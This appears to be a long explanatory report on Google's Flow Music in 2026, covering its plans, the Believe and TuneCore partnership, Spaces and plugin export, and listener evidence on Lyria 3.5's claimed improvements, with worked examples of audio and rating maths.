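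The free allowance is less clear. In May, Geeky Gadgets reported 500 credits a day, or 15,000 in a 30-day month, which is more than the Plus plan's monthly allowance. Google may have changed the figure since, or it may also give paying users daily credits. It lists "daily top-up credits" among the benefits for AI Ultra subscribers.

Users on all four plans could download songs as MP3, WAV or M4A files, or as separate stems, according to RGB.ir, which read Google's pricing and help pages in August. WAV normally keeps the full recording, while MP3 and M4A usually compress it to save space. RGB.ir considered downloads Flow Music's main advantage because, among its competitors, Udio allowed none and Suno set a monthly limit. Users had to be at least 18 and live in a supported region, but RGB.ir could not find a list of those regions.

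Forsgren wrote that Google "doesn't claim ownership of the original content generated with Flow Music," but this does not guarantee that a user holds the copyright. Google addresses commercial use separately, listing "commercial use rights" among the Flow Music benefits on its help pages for AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. RGB.ir found nothing about such rights on the general pricing page, so a musician on the free plan should check the terms before selling a song.

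Artists with unreleased music may also want to check their privacy settings. Sonilo noted in September that Google may use uploads and conversations to improve its services, although users can change this.

### The partnership with Believe and TuneCore

On 6 May 2026, Google announced a partnership with Believe, a music company that owns TuneCore and distributes and promotes artists in more than 50 countries. Under the deal, Believe offers Flow Music to artists, producers and songwriters at Believe and TuneCore.

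Those musicians could already sign up for Flow Music, as could anyone else in a supported region. The benefit for TuneCore artists was extra credits, which they claim through a banner on their dashboard. TuneCore does not say how many credits they get. It calls the partnership "exclusive", which may mean that no other distributor has a similar deal, since Flow Music itself is also open to people who don't use TuneCore.

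Believe and TuneCore also choose a smaller group of artists and producers, called "ambassadors," to meet Google's product team every week and give feedback. The ambassadors could tell Google where the tool fails in real work, but because the two partners choose them, they may include few musicians who object to AI.

Believe was investing in AI tools it considered legitimate while blocking music from those it did not. A week before the deal, its founder and chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, had said that the company automatically refused to distribute tracks from unlicensed "pirate studios", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe partners with Google to offer AI music creation tool Flow Music*. In the same interview, he predicted that generative AI would "enhance human creativity" and lead to powerful new forms of music.

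Licensing was central to that distinction. Believe also had partnerships with Udio and with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, according to Unchained Music's *Believe and TuneCore Draw the First Hard Line on AI Music Licensing* (2026). ElevenLabs had licenses from the music rights groups Merlin and Kobalt, and Udio had reached a settlement with Universal Music Group. Unchained Music, a rival distributor, pointed out that the policy works only if Believe can tell at upload which generator made a track.

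Forsgren wrote that Google trained Lyria 3 Pro on material that it and YouTube had a right to use under their terms of service, partner agreements, and the law. Those agreements may include licenses like those of ElevenLabs, but a right based on YouTube's terms of service is different from a license negotiated for AI training. A group of independent musicians had already sued Google in March over the recordings it used for Lyria 3. Believe evidently accepted Google's account, but neither company explained in the announcement how Flow Music met Believe's standard.

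Believe later also made a deal with Suno, announcing on 8 September that new models Suno was developing with the music industry would include participating artists' music (Believe, 2026). *Believe's TuneCore Switches Stance & Locks in Partnership With Suno* (Griffiths, 2026) presented this as a reversal, though it fits a policy based on licensing. Artists who agree to join the Suno deal will be paid for their music, whereas Forsgren's announcement in May offered artists a tool and a say in its development, but no payment for recordings used in training.

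## Spaces: the July upgrade and what followed

TuneCore tells its artists that Spaces users can build instruments, synthesizers, effects and even a whole DAW. In July, Google added song generation and other Flow Music functions to Spaces. In October, it began letting producers take what they had built into their own studio software.

### What users could build before July

Google pitched Spaces in February 2026 as a way to give musicians more control. Roman promised his team would be "laser-focused on creative control for artists" and gave Spaces as his example.

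The simplest Space Google showed was a mini keyboard that users play with the keys of their computer, according to MusicRadar. An instrument like this needs little code. The program gives each key a pitch, produces a tone at that pitch, and stops when the user lets go. In standard tuning, twelve equal steps double the frequency:

frequency = 440 × 2^(*n*/12)

Here *n* is the number of steps above the A that orchestras tune to. Middle C is nine steps below that A, so *n* is −9 and the frequency is about 262 Hz. Someone who wanted a scale with 19 steps to the octave, which a standard piano isn't built to play, could ask the AI for one, and it would mainly have to change the 12 to 19.

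Google's more ambitious example, Node Atlas, is a modular patching environment with blocks for synthesis, sample playback, modulation and effects. A user might connect a buzzing tone to a filter that removes high frequencies, then use a slow wave to control the filter, so the sound brightens and darkens every few seconds. Because Node Atlas is itself a tool for building instruments, users can try a new idea by moving a wire instead of describing it to the AI.

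MusicRadar's writer built two instruments in about ten minutes. One was a granular synthesizer, which cuts a sound into tiny fragments and layers them into a new texture. The other was a basic drum machine in the style of the Roland TR-909, a staple of house and techno. It had probabilistic sequencing, in which each step in the pattern has a certain chance of playing. If 16 hi-hat steps each have a 50% chance, the machine plays eight per bar on average, and the hits vary from bar to bar.

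The writer had a lot of fun but found Spaces "a little glitchy and unpredictable". The trial was short and took place in the week Google took over the platform, so it is weak evidence of how reliable Spaces is now.

Flow Music displays public Spaces on its homepage alongside songs, playlists and videos. A drummer who liked the drum machine but wanted an uneven rhythm could remix that Space and ask for 14 steps instead of 16.

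Google scheduled a live demonstration of the tool before the upgrade. SXSW London's listing, *Google DeepMind* (2026), describes a 45-minute session on 4 June with Myriam Hamed Torres, who had co-written the announcement of Lyria 3. The plan was to turn the audience's ideas into a working instrument on the spot and also demonstrate SynthID, Google's watermark.

### What Google added on 24 July

In its post on X, Google described Spaces as "our vibe coding tool for building any custom instrument or music app". According to Music Business Worldwide, the company also listed new functions available inside Spaces, including song generation, stem splitting, images and videos.

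Most of these functions had been elsewhere on the platform. In June, Google had separate help pages for creating songs, Spaces and music videos.

How much the upgrade matters depends on what "inside Spaces" means. It could mean only that someone building an app can also generate a song in the same window, which saves some switching. Or it could mean that the apps themselves can use Google's generators, so a user could build an app with a button that composes a new song.

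Google's wording fits both meanings, but its list suggests the broader one. Image and video generation would be strange additions to an instrument builder unless people could build apps around them. Under the broader meaning, a music game could have a new soundtrack for each level, or a songwriting exercise could supply a verse and leave the chorus to the user. The instruments MusicRadar described in February made sound by synthesis or by playing samples, and neither method can produce a finished song with a singer.

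For the first few days, the songs came from Lyria 3 Pro, since Lyria 3.5 reached Flow Music on 29 July.

### An example: a practice tool for bass players

The following app is an illustration and not a Space that Google has shown. It assumes that apps can use the generators.

A bass player wants songs to play along with. She asks Spaces for a tool that lets her choose a style, key and tempo, generates a song, splits it into stems, and gives her a volume slider for each stem. Spaces writes the code and displays the app. She enters "slow funk", E minor and 90 BPM, and the rest takes three steps:

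1. The app sends a prompt to Lyria, which returns one stereo recording.
2. The stem splitter separates the recording into vocals, drums, bass and everything else.
3. The app plays the four stems in sync, and she pulls the bass slider down to zero.

Digital sound is a list of numbers, so mixing stems is a matter of multiplying each one by its slider setting and adding the results:

output = 1 × vocals + 1 × drums + 0 × bass + 1 × other

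Suppose that at one instant the vocals are at 0.20, the drums at −0.10, the bass at 0.30 and the other instruments at 0.05. The full mix is 0.45, and without the bass it is 0.15.

Some bass will remain, because the splitter has to estimate the layers from a finished mix. If a tenth of the bass ends up in the "other" stem, that stem rises to 0.08 and the output is 0.18. The player hears a faint bass line under her own, which hardly matters for practice but would matter more to a producer using the stem on a record.

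She may then want to loop a difficult passage. A bar of four beats at 90 BPM lasts 4 × 60 / 90 = 2.67 seconds, so the app sets a four-bar loop to 10.67 seconds. But the model may not have matched the requested tempo exactly. If the song runs at 91 BPM, four bars last 10.55 seconds, and each repeat will start about a tenth of a second late. She could ask for a control to adjust the ends of the loop by ear.

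Slowing the song down is also likely to cause trouble. The simplest way is to play the recording more slowly, but this also lowers the pitch. At 80% speed, the pitch drops by 3.9 semitones, and a song in E minor sounds close to C minor. She would notice as soon as she played her lowest string, and she could tell Spaces to keep the pitch the same. The AI would then have to use time-stretching, a more complicated method.

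She can hear both faults without reading any code. She may take longer to notice silent ones, such as an app that fails to save her settings.

Each new song would presumably use the usual number of credits, which Google estimates at about five. If Spaces offers the generators only alongside the apps, the tool is still possible, but she would have to generate each song, split it into stems and load them herself.

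### Is Spaces an all-in-one studio?

The day after the announcement, Mirchandani described Spaces as "becoming an all-in-one AI music studio". A music studio has to let people record, arrange several tracks, mix them and export the result.

Flow Music users can download songs in three audio formats and as separate stems. According to RGB.ir, they can also download several songs at once as a zip file.

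Users can mix a song by asking Producer for changes, such as a punchier bass, or by splitting the song into stems and running one through an effect they have built. A mixing engineer makes hundreds of small adjustments to a song, often while it plays, and moving a slider is much faster than typing a request. Users could have Spaces build sliders like those in the practice tool, but they would have to think to ask for them.

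Flow Music also accepts recorded audio, uploaded files and images, according to Geeky Gadgets, so a singer can hum an idea and have the platform develop it. Studio recording usually means adding a performance to existing tracks, which is more demanding. The singer hears the band through headphones, and the program has to line up her voice with it afterwards because sound takes time to pass through a computer. Without this correction, her part might land 20 or 30 milliseconds late. Google did not list this kind of recording among the July additions.

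Arrangement is the biggest gap. In a DAW, each instrument has its own track on a shared timeline, and the producer can move a guitar part two bars later without touching the drums. Flow Music's tools for replacing and extending sections work on the song as a whole. Splitting the song produces separate layers, but the user still needs somewhere to arrange them.

Google's App Store listing says people can also make "personalized DAWs" in Spaces, with the slogan "Your space, your code." A simple DAW, with a few tracks and volume controls, is not much harder to build than the practice tool. One that someone could rely on for an album also needs to let users undo mistakes, keep dozens of tracks in sync and never lose a recording, which makes it a far larger program than the synthesizer and drum machine MusicRadar made in ten minutes.

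The "all-in-one" description was premature in July because the upgrade was weakest in recording and arranging, which ordinary studios do every day. It was strongest in generating music, which is not something those studios do.

### Suno Studio and Udio Sessions

Music Business Worldwide wrote that the additions moved Flow Music closer to Suno and Udio, which had released their own editing tools the year before. The three products overlap, but users work differently in each.

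| | Spaces | Suno Studio | Udio Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | By February 2026, upgraded in July | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Where users work | In an app they have described | On a multitrack timeline | In a visual editor for a track |
| Main functions | Building apps; generating and editing songs; splitting stems | Generating and editing separate parts; splitting stems | Moving, extending and replacing sections |
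| Taking work elsewhere | Audio files and stems; plugins since October 2026 | Audio and MIDI, with a monthly download limit | No downloads as of August 2026 |

Suno Studio is the closest of the three to an ordinary digital audio workstation. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* compares it to standard music software, except that users can generate a beat instead of dragging one in. They can change the pitch, tempo and volume, isolate the vocals, or replace only the snare drum. They can also type requests such as "make the synth sound more dreamy", or start from a hummed melody.

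Suno Studio can export MIDI as well as audio. MIDI records which notes to play, when and how hard, but contains no sound. A producer who likes a generated bass line can load the notes into another program, correct one of them, and play the line on a different instrument. With an audio stem, the producer gets the sound of the bass but has to work out the notes.

Making Scene's *Suno Studio* calls the product a "Generative Audio Workstation" and a "paradigm shift", and contrasts it with plugins that add AI to an existing DAW. TechRadar's comparison with standard music software seems more accurate, since the timeline, tracks and volume controls are what a DAW user would expect. BetaNews' *Suno Studio is an AI-powered audio workstation for artists and producers* reported at launch that Suno was still working on improvements, so the product has probably changed since then.

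Udio designed Sessions for people who use several programs. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said at the launch that artists and producers were "often jumping between platforms to shape their sound", and that Sessions would fit into that way of working. But by August 2026, Udio did not let users download anything, according to RGB.ir. Sessions may still be a convenient editor, but producers can hardly use it alongside a DAW if they cannot download their music.

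Suno Studio would be a better choice for a musician who wants to arrange a song on a timeline, because it already has one. Spaces suits someone who wants an instrument or effect that does not exist yet. Until October, though, anyone who built one could use it only in Flow Music.

### Exporting a Space as a plugin

Google had promoted Spaces as a way to make plugins well before users could export them. The Neuron introduced its April demonstration with Google's Kendall Rankin by giving the example of a custom plugin for Pro Tools "or whatever DAW you use".

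Google added export to VST3 and AU in early October. In the announcement, which Synthtopia quoted, Google said that every artist works differently and that the change would bring custom tools into "familiar production workflows". On 7 October, the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch's *Google「Flow Music」、自然言語で作った音楽ツールをVST3/AUプラグインとして書き出し可能に* (2026) described the change as a way to export instruments and effects.

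A DAW passes sound to an effect plugin in short blocks, for example 256 samples per channel. The plugin has to return each block before the DAW needs the next one. At 44.1 kHz, this leaves 256 / 44,100 of a second, or 5.8 milliseconds. If the plugin is late, the listener hears a click or a gap. An instrument plugin has the same deadline but receives MIDI notes and returns sound.

An echo shows why a producer would want a Space in this form. To repeat each sound one beat later at 120 BPM, the effect stores the last half second, or 22,050 numbers, and adds a quieter copy to the new sound:

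output now = input now + 0.5 × input 22,050 numbers ago

In the browser, the user would have to enter the tempo. A plugin can read it from the DAW, so if the producer changes the tempo to 100 BPM, the plugin can lengthen the delay to 26,460 numbers and keep the echo on the beat. The DAW can also save the plugin's settings with the project and change them at set points in the song, such as by turning up the echo only in the last chorus.

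A Space starts as a browser app, which a DAW cannot run directly. An export tool can either translate the code into a native program or wrap the app and a small browser engine in a plugin. Translated code usually runs faster, but wrapping makes it easier to keep the app's original appearance. In its announcement, as quoted by Synthtopia, Google explains why producers might want the export but not which method it uses.

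The two formats, VST3 and AU, work in most popular DAWs. Logic uses AU, which works only on Apple devices, and Ableton accepts both on a Mac. Windows users need VST3.

Compatibility with Pro Tools, the program in The Neuron's example, is less certain. Pro Tools has long required plugins in AAX, a format owned by its developer, Avid. The Infinite Crate, Magenta's plugin for Lyria RealTime, comes in VST3 and AU but not AAX. But Dubspot's *Stable Audio Plugin* says that the makers of that plugin, which uses the same two formats, list Pro Tools as compatible. It would be safer for a Pro Tools user to test a simple Space before building a complicated one.

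After export, a synthesizer or an echo can run entirely on the user's computer, but Lyria runs on Google's servers. The Infinite Crate therefore requires a Gemini API key, a code that gives a program access to Google's models. An exported Space that generates songs would need some similar connection. In the bass practice tool, the sliders could work offline with stems already saved, but the button that makes a new song would need to reach Google's servers.

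Anyone who mainly wants to generate music inside a DAW may prefer a dedicated plugin such as Stable Audio's, which loads as an instrument, follows the project's tempo and produces anything from a short section to a six-minute song. Dubspot describes it as an early beta for the Mac, with a Windows version to come. Unlike an exported Space, which can be a tool nobody else has, the plugin gives every user the same generator.

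### Rivals and reactions

Two weeks earlier, Synthtopia's *Minimal Instruments Nagi Offers A No-Code Route To Building Native Audio Plugins* (2026) reported on another way to make plugins without programming. Nagi is a desktop program in which users build a plugin by connecting ready-made blocks such as oscillators, filters and reverbs. On request, an AI assistant can write parts of the plugin in Faust, an audio programming language.

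Nagi requires more knowledge than Spaces but gives users more control. They can see how the sound travels through the blocks, open and correct the code, and listen to the plugin before exporting it. If an effect built in Spaces sounds wrong, someone who doesn't program can only describe the problem again. Nagi also runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, stores projects on the user's computer, and requires no account. It exports VST3 and CLAP, a newer open format, but not AU, so Logic users would find Google's export more useful.

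Synthtopia's article on the Spaces export asked readers whether they wanted to make their own audio tools, or whether the "explosion" of new applications was creating "noise". The question reflects a wider concern among people who follow music software. In *APG in the Age of A.I*, Smith describes a "phenomenal" increase over several months in the number of products developers submit to the review site Audio Plugin Guy, and considers it safe to assume that AI is the main reason. This is one editor's impression of submissions to one site, and it concerns AI programming in general rather than Google. Still, people who have to sort through new plugins might not welcome a tool that lets anyone make more.

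Much depends on whether people publish what they make. Google's announcement presents the export as a way for producers to make tools that suit their own habits, and an echo effect that a producer builds for a single album won't end up in anyone's inbox. But Flow Music also encourages users to share and remix Spaces, and a plugin is easier to sell than a browser app that runs on Google's site.

### Tools from the Flow Music Sessions artists

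On 19 November, six weeks after the export became available, Doyle published a selection of work from Google's artist residency programs. The program for musicians is called Flow Music Sessions and is unrelated to Udio's editor. Doyle presented custom audio tools alongside visual works from the artists who used Flow, so Google was treating the tools as creative projects. The artists presumably built them in Spaces, the part of Flow Music for building such tools.

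Google ran the residencies and chose which projects to present, so the showcase is better evidence of what musicians can do with Google's support than of what a typical subscriber will achieve. It would be more telling if musicians with no connection to Google used an exported Space on their own records.

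## The launch of Lyria 3.5 and the evidence for its claims

Google's announcement of 29 July is only a few sentences long. Google promised "significant advancements across musicality, lyrics, and vocal quality", along with more control, and made four claims:

- **Musicality:** richer, more complex melodies that sound more natural.
- **Lyrics:** better words that follow the prompt more closely, with more "structural awareness".
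- **Vocals:** more realistic and expressive singing, with better pronunciation.
- **Control:** tempo and duration are easier to set.

All four claims are comparisons, but Google did not say what it was comparing Lyria 3.5 with. It probably meant Lyria 3 Pro, which Flow Music had used until then. Android Authority's *Google’s new Lyria 3.5 model promises richer, more emotional music* (2026) attributes the comparison with "the previous model" to Google, but the summary at the top of the article lists the improvements as facts, without attribution.

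### What a listener could check

Tempo and duration are the easiest to test. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts asks for a French pop song at 110 BPM, which is 55 beats in 30 seconds. If a listener counts 52, the song runs at 104. Software can count beats in many songs at once, but it sometimes reports double the tempo, such as 164 for a slow groove at 82. The music player shows the duration. The claim would fail if a request for 60 seconds often produced two minutes, or if Lyria 3 Pro hit the requested tempo and length as often as Lyria 3.5.

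A listener can check the lyrics by comparing the text that Lyria returns with the prompt. If the prompt asks for two verses about a night train, a chorus after each, and a bridge, then a missing bridge or a chorus with new words each time would count against "structural awareness". Whether the lines are any good is a matter of taste. Google's claim about following the prompt concerns only the lyrics, so a piano instead of the requested guitar would be a fault but wouldn't disprove the claim.

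Pronunciation can be measured by having someone who has not seen the lyrics write down what they hear:

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the lyrics

Six wrong words and three missing ones in a 150-word lyric give an error rate of 6%. Both models should sing the same lyrics, since some words are harder to make out than others. The listener should also be a native speaker. Google DeepMind's sample prompts include songs in Spanish and Hindi, and a low error rate in English is weak evidence of a low rate in either language.

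A user could test the claim of more expressive vocals by having Lyria 3.5 sing the same lyrics twice, once as a celebration and once as a farewell, and asking listeners which is which. If they guessed no better than they did with Lyria 3 Pro's songs, that would be evidence against the claim.

The claim about melody is the hardest to test because making a melody more complex can make it sound less natural. One measure of complexity is entropy, which shows how unpredictable the notes are. A melody that uses four notes equally often has an entropy of 2 bits per note, and one that uses eight equally often has 3. But random notes score higher than most good tunes. To support the claim, Google would need to show that the new melodies are more varied and that listeners also find them more natural.

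One song is not enough for any of these tests, since the same prompt can give a different result each time. Suppose Lyria 3 Pro gets the tempo right in 80% of songs and Lyria 3.5 in 90%. With 20 songs from each model, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement itself. With 200 songs from each, it falls to 3.5 points, and a 10-point gap would be convincing. At Google's estimate of five credits per song, 200 songs would use a third of the Starter plan's monthly allowance.

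### What Google left out

Google published no new benchmark scores with the launch, as 李 noted. The announcement doesn't mention Lyria 3 Pro or explain how Google trained the new model. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that it also doesn't mention the watermark or repeat the copyright assurances that accompanied Lyria 3. It has no named author, whereas two product managers signed the February announcement. As evidence, Google offered a sample song with a female pop vocal, but a developer can be expected to choose a good sample.

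Google DeepMind has given Lyria 3.5 its own model card, which is the place to look for more information. *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, dates the card to 29 July, the day of the launch. The earlier Lyria 3 card says it covers "subsequent versions", but it does not mention Lyria 3.5, so its results can't show whether the new model is better than Lyria 3 Pro.

Another developer gave more detail in the same month. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test in which 50 professionals with music-making experience compared Qwen-Music with named rivals. They preferred it to MiniMax Music 2.6 in 66.7% of comparisons, to Suno V5 in 55.4%, and to Suno V5.5 in 50.3%, which is nearly a tie. The test is not independent because the developers ran it themselves, but readers can see who judged the songs and how large each lead was. Qwen-Music's lead was smaller against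 the older MiniMax Music 2.5+ (59.1%) than against 2.6, so listeners may not prefer a newer version of a model.

### What software can measure

Software can score thousands of songs without anyone listening to them. A common measure of how well a song matches its prompt is the CLAP score, which Adorni and colleagues used in their comparison of Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. One network turns the text into a list of numbers, and another turns the recording into a list of the same length. Developers train the two on captioned audio so that matching texts and recordings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

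score = (**t** · **a**) / (|**t**| × |**a**|)

Here **t** is the list for the text and **a** is the list for the audio. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If **t** is (0.6, 0.8) and **a** is (0.8, 0.6), both have length 1, and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Unrelated lists score close to 0.

CLAP scores measure how well music matches a text prompt, and a dull jazz song can match the word "jazz" as well as a good one. In *Instrumental Text-to-Music Generation with Auxiliary Conditioning Branches* (2026), one of the researchers rated music from several versions of a model on a scale of 1 to 5. The worst versions got 2.15 to 2.65 for overall preference and the others got 2.7 to 2.9, but the gap was "essentially invisible" in the CLAP scores. The ratings came from one person and covered only 20 prompts, though the gap also appeared in the scores from two of the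 automated judges.

Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD, compares a collection of generated clips with a collection of real music. Software describes each clip in numbers, then compares the average and the spread of the two collections. With only one number per clip, the formula is

FAD = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)²

If the real music has an average of 5 and a spread of 2, and the generated music has an average of 6 and a spread of 1, the FAD is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FAD is better. FAD cannot score a single song, and the result depends on the reference collection, so good experimental rock could score badly against a collection of pop. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that FAD measures similarity to a reference collection, not what people prefer.

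Their own alternative is a small network trained on about 17,500 pairs of clips that people had judged. On 2,035 new pairs, its choice matched the human one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match rate was about 97% when it gave the two clips very different scores, but no better than chance when the scores were close. It does not receive the lyrics, so it cannot detect whether a singer got the words right.

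Such a judge is least reliable on a new model. Kim and colleagues warn that if a system was released after the judge was trained, the judge may score all of that system's output too high or too low. Correcting this requires new human votes.

Adorni and colleagues' benchmark, published in September, did not include Lyria 3.5, but it shows why one automated score isn't enough. Its measures of text match, genre, and tempo and tone color agreed only weakly on individual tracks, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.28. For example, a song can match the prompt's description well and still have the wrong tempo.

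### How votes become ratings

Blind listening tests measure preference directly. People hear two songs made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made each, and pick one. Kim and colleagues explain that this works better than marks out of five because people use such scales differently and their standards drift from one session to the next. Someone who never gives a five can still say which of two songs they prefer.

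Comparing two models fairly is harder with music than with text because only some music models can sing, accept lyrics or accept a requested length. *Music Arena* (2025) describes an academic website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote on the results. A language model first identifies which music models can handle each prompt.

The votes then become ratings, usually through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every music model a strength, *s*, and assumes that

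chance that A beats B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, its estimated strength is three times B's. With many models, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so two models can be compared even if they have rarely met. The Elo scale, borrowed from chess, expresses the same thing in points:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is A's lead in points. A lead of 100 means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. Each rating depends on which model the organizers use as a reference point, so what matters is the difference between two ratings.

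### How Lyria 3.5 did with listeners

One independent blind test does cover Lyria 3.5. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs an arena where evaluators it has vetted compare songs. They must hear at least ten seconds of each before voting, according to the firm's *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm adjusts all tracks to the same loudness so that none can win on volume alone. In the vocal test, each model writes its own lyrics and makes a song of about three minutes.

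The ratings below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a leaderboard of 13 models that uses a statistical method the firm introduced in October 2026. "Samples" presumably means the number of comparisons for each model.

| Model | Elo | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 3,037 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 3,107 |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045–1081 | 3,097 |
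| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 3,164 |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 1030–1066 | 3,158 |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 3,220 |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | reference point | 3,299 |

Lyria 3.5 leads Lyria 3 Pro by three points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win 50.4% of their pairings. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true difference could plausibly range from 22 points in Lyria 3 Pro's favor to 28 in Lyria 3.5's. Even at the upper end, Lyria 3.5 would win only 54% of the time.

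The evaluators liked the older model about as much as Lyria 3.5. This is awkward for Google, because the test covers melody, lyrics and singing together, and Google claimed "significant advancements" in those areas. In September, Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) went further and called Lyria 3.5 "our best-sounding music generation model".

The test could still miss real improvements. An evaluator casts one vote for the whole song, so clearer pronunciation might be offset by a duller melody. Someone who votes after ten seconds of each song may not have heard a chorus, let alone whether it repeats with the same words. Every song has roughly the same target length, so the test doesn't measure how well a model controls duration. Artificial Analysis also limits prompts from the public to 200 characters, which is too short for Google DeepMind's French pop example.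 A model that follows long prompts better would gain little from short ones, though Artificial Analysis's own prompts may be longer.

Suno v6 leads Lyria 3.5 by 93 points, which corresponds to winning 63% of pairings. Music Business Worldwide's headline in July began "Watch out, Suno", but this evidence suggests that the new model posed little competitive threat to Suno.

Lyria 3.5 scored slightly lower than Lyria 3 Pro in music without singing. On Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, which appears to predate the October change, Lyria 3.5 has 1085 points from 2,208 samples and Lyria 3 Pro has 1102 from 2,959. The margins of error are 14 and 13 points, so the 17-point gap could be chance, but the scores don't support the claim of better musicality. These ratings aren't comparable with the vocal ones because the two leaderboards use different reference points and the older one relied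 on users' votes.

Instrumental ratings are measured relative to Lyria 2, which is set at 1000. Lyria 3 Pro rates 102 points higher, which means it wins about 64% of pairings with Lyria 2, so listeners noticed Google's progress between the two models. The leaderboard also includes the FUZZ models from the company that built ProducerAI. Lyria 3 Pro leads the best of these by 68 points, which means it wins about 60% of the time. For instrumental music at least, Flow Music users probably gained more when Google replaced the platform's original model than when it moved from Lyria 3 Pro to Lyria 3.5.

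## Gizmodo's test and other hands-on reviews

Mike Pearl's review for Gizmodo appeared on 30 July, the day after Lyria 3.5 reached Flow Music. He began with the sample song in Google's announcement. He called it pleasant but already knew he never wanted to hear it again. He classed it as "Taco Bell pop", his name for songs that are not quite good enough for the radio and end up playing in Taco Bell.

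Pearl then signed up for Flow Music, where Producer prompted him to say what he had been listening to. He had been listening to Black Midi, a London experimental rock band, but he assumed that Google would not want to imitate a specific band for copyright reasons. He instead described the band at length without naming it, taking part of the text from Wikipedia. He listed math rock, progressive rock, post-punk and avant-jazz, and mentioned the "Windmill scene", a group of bands that came up around a London pub. He added that the songs have a lot of words, often spoken very fast, and tell disjointed, often disturbing stories.

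Flow Music turned this reply into "The Cartographer's Lung", which Pearl gave "an F-minus-minus at sounding like Black Midi". He thought it sounded a little like the Starlight Mints, an early-2000s band, or like someone making fun of them. In the lyrics, a map tells the traveler to "turn at the third spleen", where there is only a field of rusted nails. The singer pronounces "cathedral" as "Cathy-drull".

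Pearl called it "a very bad song" but added, "I like this terrible song." It reminded him of 2022, when AI products were "wild and unpredictable" and fun. The praise is awkward for Google, which had promised more natural melodies and better pronunciation, because Pearl mostly enjoyed the song for its flaws.

### Prompt adherence and pronunciation

In its announcement, Google DeepMind claimed "improved prompt adherence" only for the lyrics, and the song's lyrics followed the prompt better than Pearl's grade suggests. He had unintentionally asked for a disjointed and disturbing story. The lyrics fit that request, with a compass that points down into "the black lard of the soil" and a narrator who finds that the center of the map is his own left lung.

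Separately, the song didn't sound like the band. The prompt may be part of the reason, since hundreds of bands fit those four genre labels, and the phrase "Windmill scene" helps only if the model learned it in training. Pearl published only part of his description, so the rest may have been more precise. Naming a singer might not have helped, because Google's filters block requests for particular artists' voices, according to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*.

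"Cathy-drull" does count against the claim of better pronunciation, but only a little. Suppose that Lyria 3 Pro mispronounces a word in 50% of its songs, and that Lyria 3.5 either does the same or has cut the rate to 25%. These rates are invented, but they show how much one song can reveal. A mistake is twice as likely if nothing has improved:

0.50 / 0.25 = 2

Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of an improvement should now lower it to 33%. If the next song had no mistakes, the chance would rise to 43%. Pearl stopped after one song and did not try the same text with Lyria 3 Pro.

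Producer may also have lost some detail about Black Midi if it reworded Pearl's description before passing it to Lyria. A developer could test this by sending the same text directly to Lyria 3.5, which became possible in September.

Pearl also reviewed only the first result and didn't use the options for refining the song, although Google designed Flow Music for repeated changes. In The Neuron's April demonstration of Flow Music, the presenter and Google's Kendall Rankin asked for a garage rock song about AI. According to the newsletter, the first version was clumsy but the second was what they wanted. Rankin works on the product, and the demonstration used an older model, so it doesn't prove that a second attempt would have fixed "The Cartographer's Lung".

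### Other reviewers' experiences

Hands-on reviews of Lyria 3.5 are scarce, since much of the press coverage only reported what Google had announced. The closest comparison is Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini's Lyria 3*, which covers an earlier model.

The reviewer called the first song, a rap, "quite bad". The reviewer found the beat decent but thought the rapper sounded like a devoted Will Smith fan performing in an after-school talent show. The reviewer enjoyed one line, a shout to the crowd that the whole city was buried under snow, and ended up treating the song as comedy. The second was a rock song based on a photo of a favorite memory. According to the headline, one of the three songs was "shockingly good".

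Both reviewers criticized the lyrics and vocal delivery, and both found a bad song funny. MusicRadar's writer similarly enjoyed Spaces in February but found it glitchy and unpredictable. A songwriter with a particular sound in mind would have less patience with that than someone playing around for an evening.

The reviewer at Tom's Guide got both a bad song and a very good one in only three attempts. The prompts differed and the model was older, so this is weak evidence of Lyria 3.5's average quality, but it suggests that Pearl might have written a different review if he had made two more songs.

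### AI music on streaming services

Pearl preferred his terrible song to most AI music, which he thinks is "so safe and hard to notice" that people can slip it into streaming services. He also complained that people generate it to get rich quick. Figures from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used software to detect AI tracks since early 2025, support the second complaint better than the first.

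AI-generated tracks passed half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time a week before Pearl's review, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Wendel, writing for Deezer, says these tracks make up more than half of uploads "on peak days", so the share on an ordinary day may be lower. The Next Web says that more than half of new uploads are AI-generated, without mentioning peak days.

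People listen to very little of this music. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still applies, and AI tracks get 3% of streams, the genuine share is

3% × 15% = 0.45%

or about one stream in 220. If AI tracks get 1% of streams, it is one in 670. The true share could be higher, since 85% is the upper limit of Deezer's estimate.

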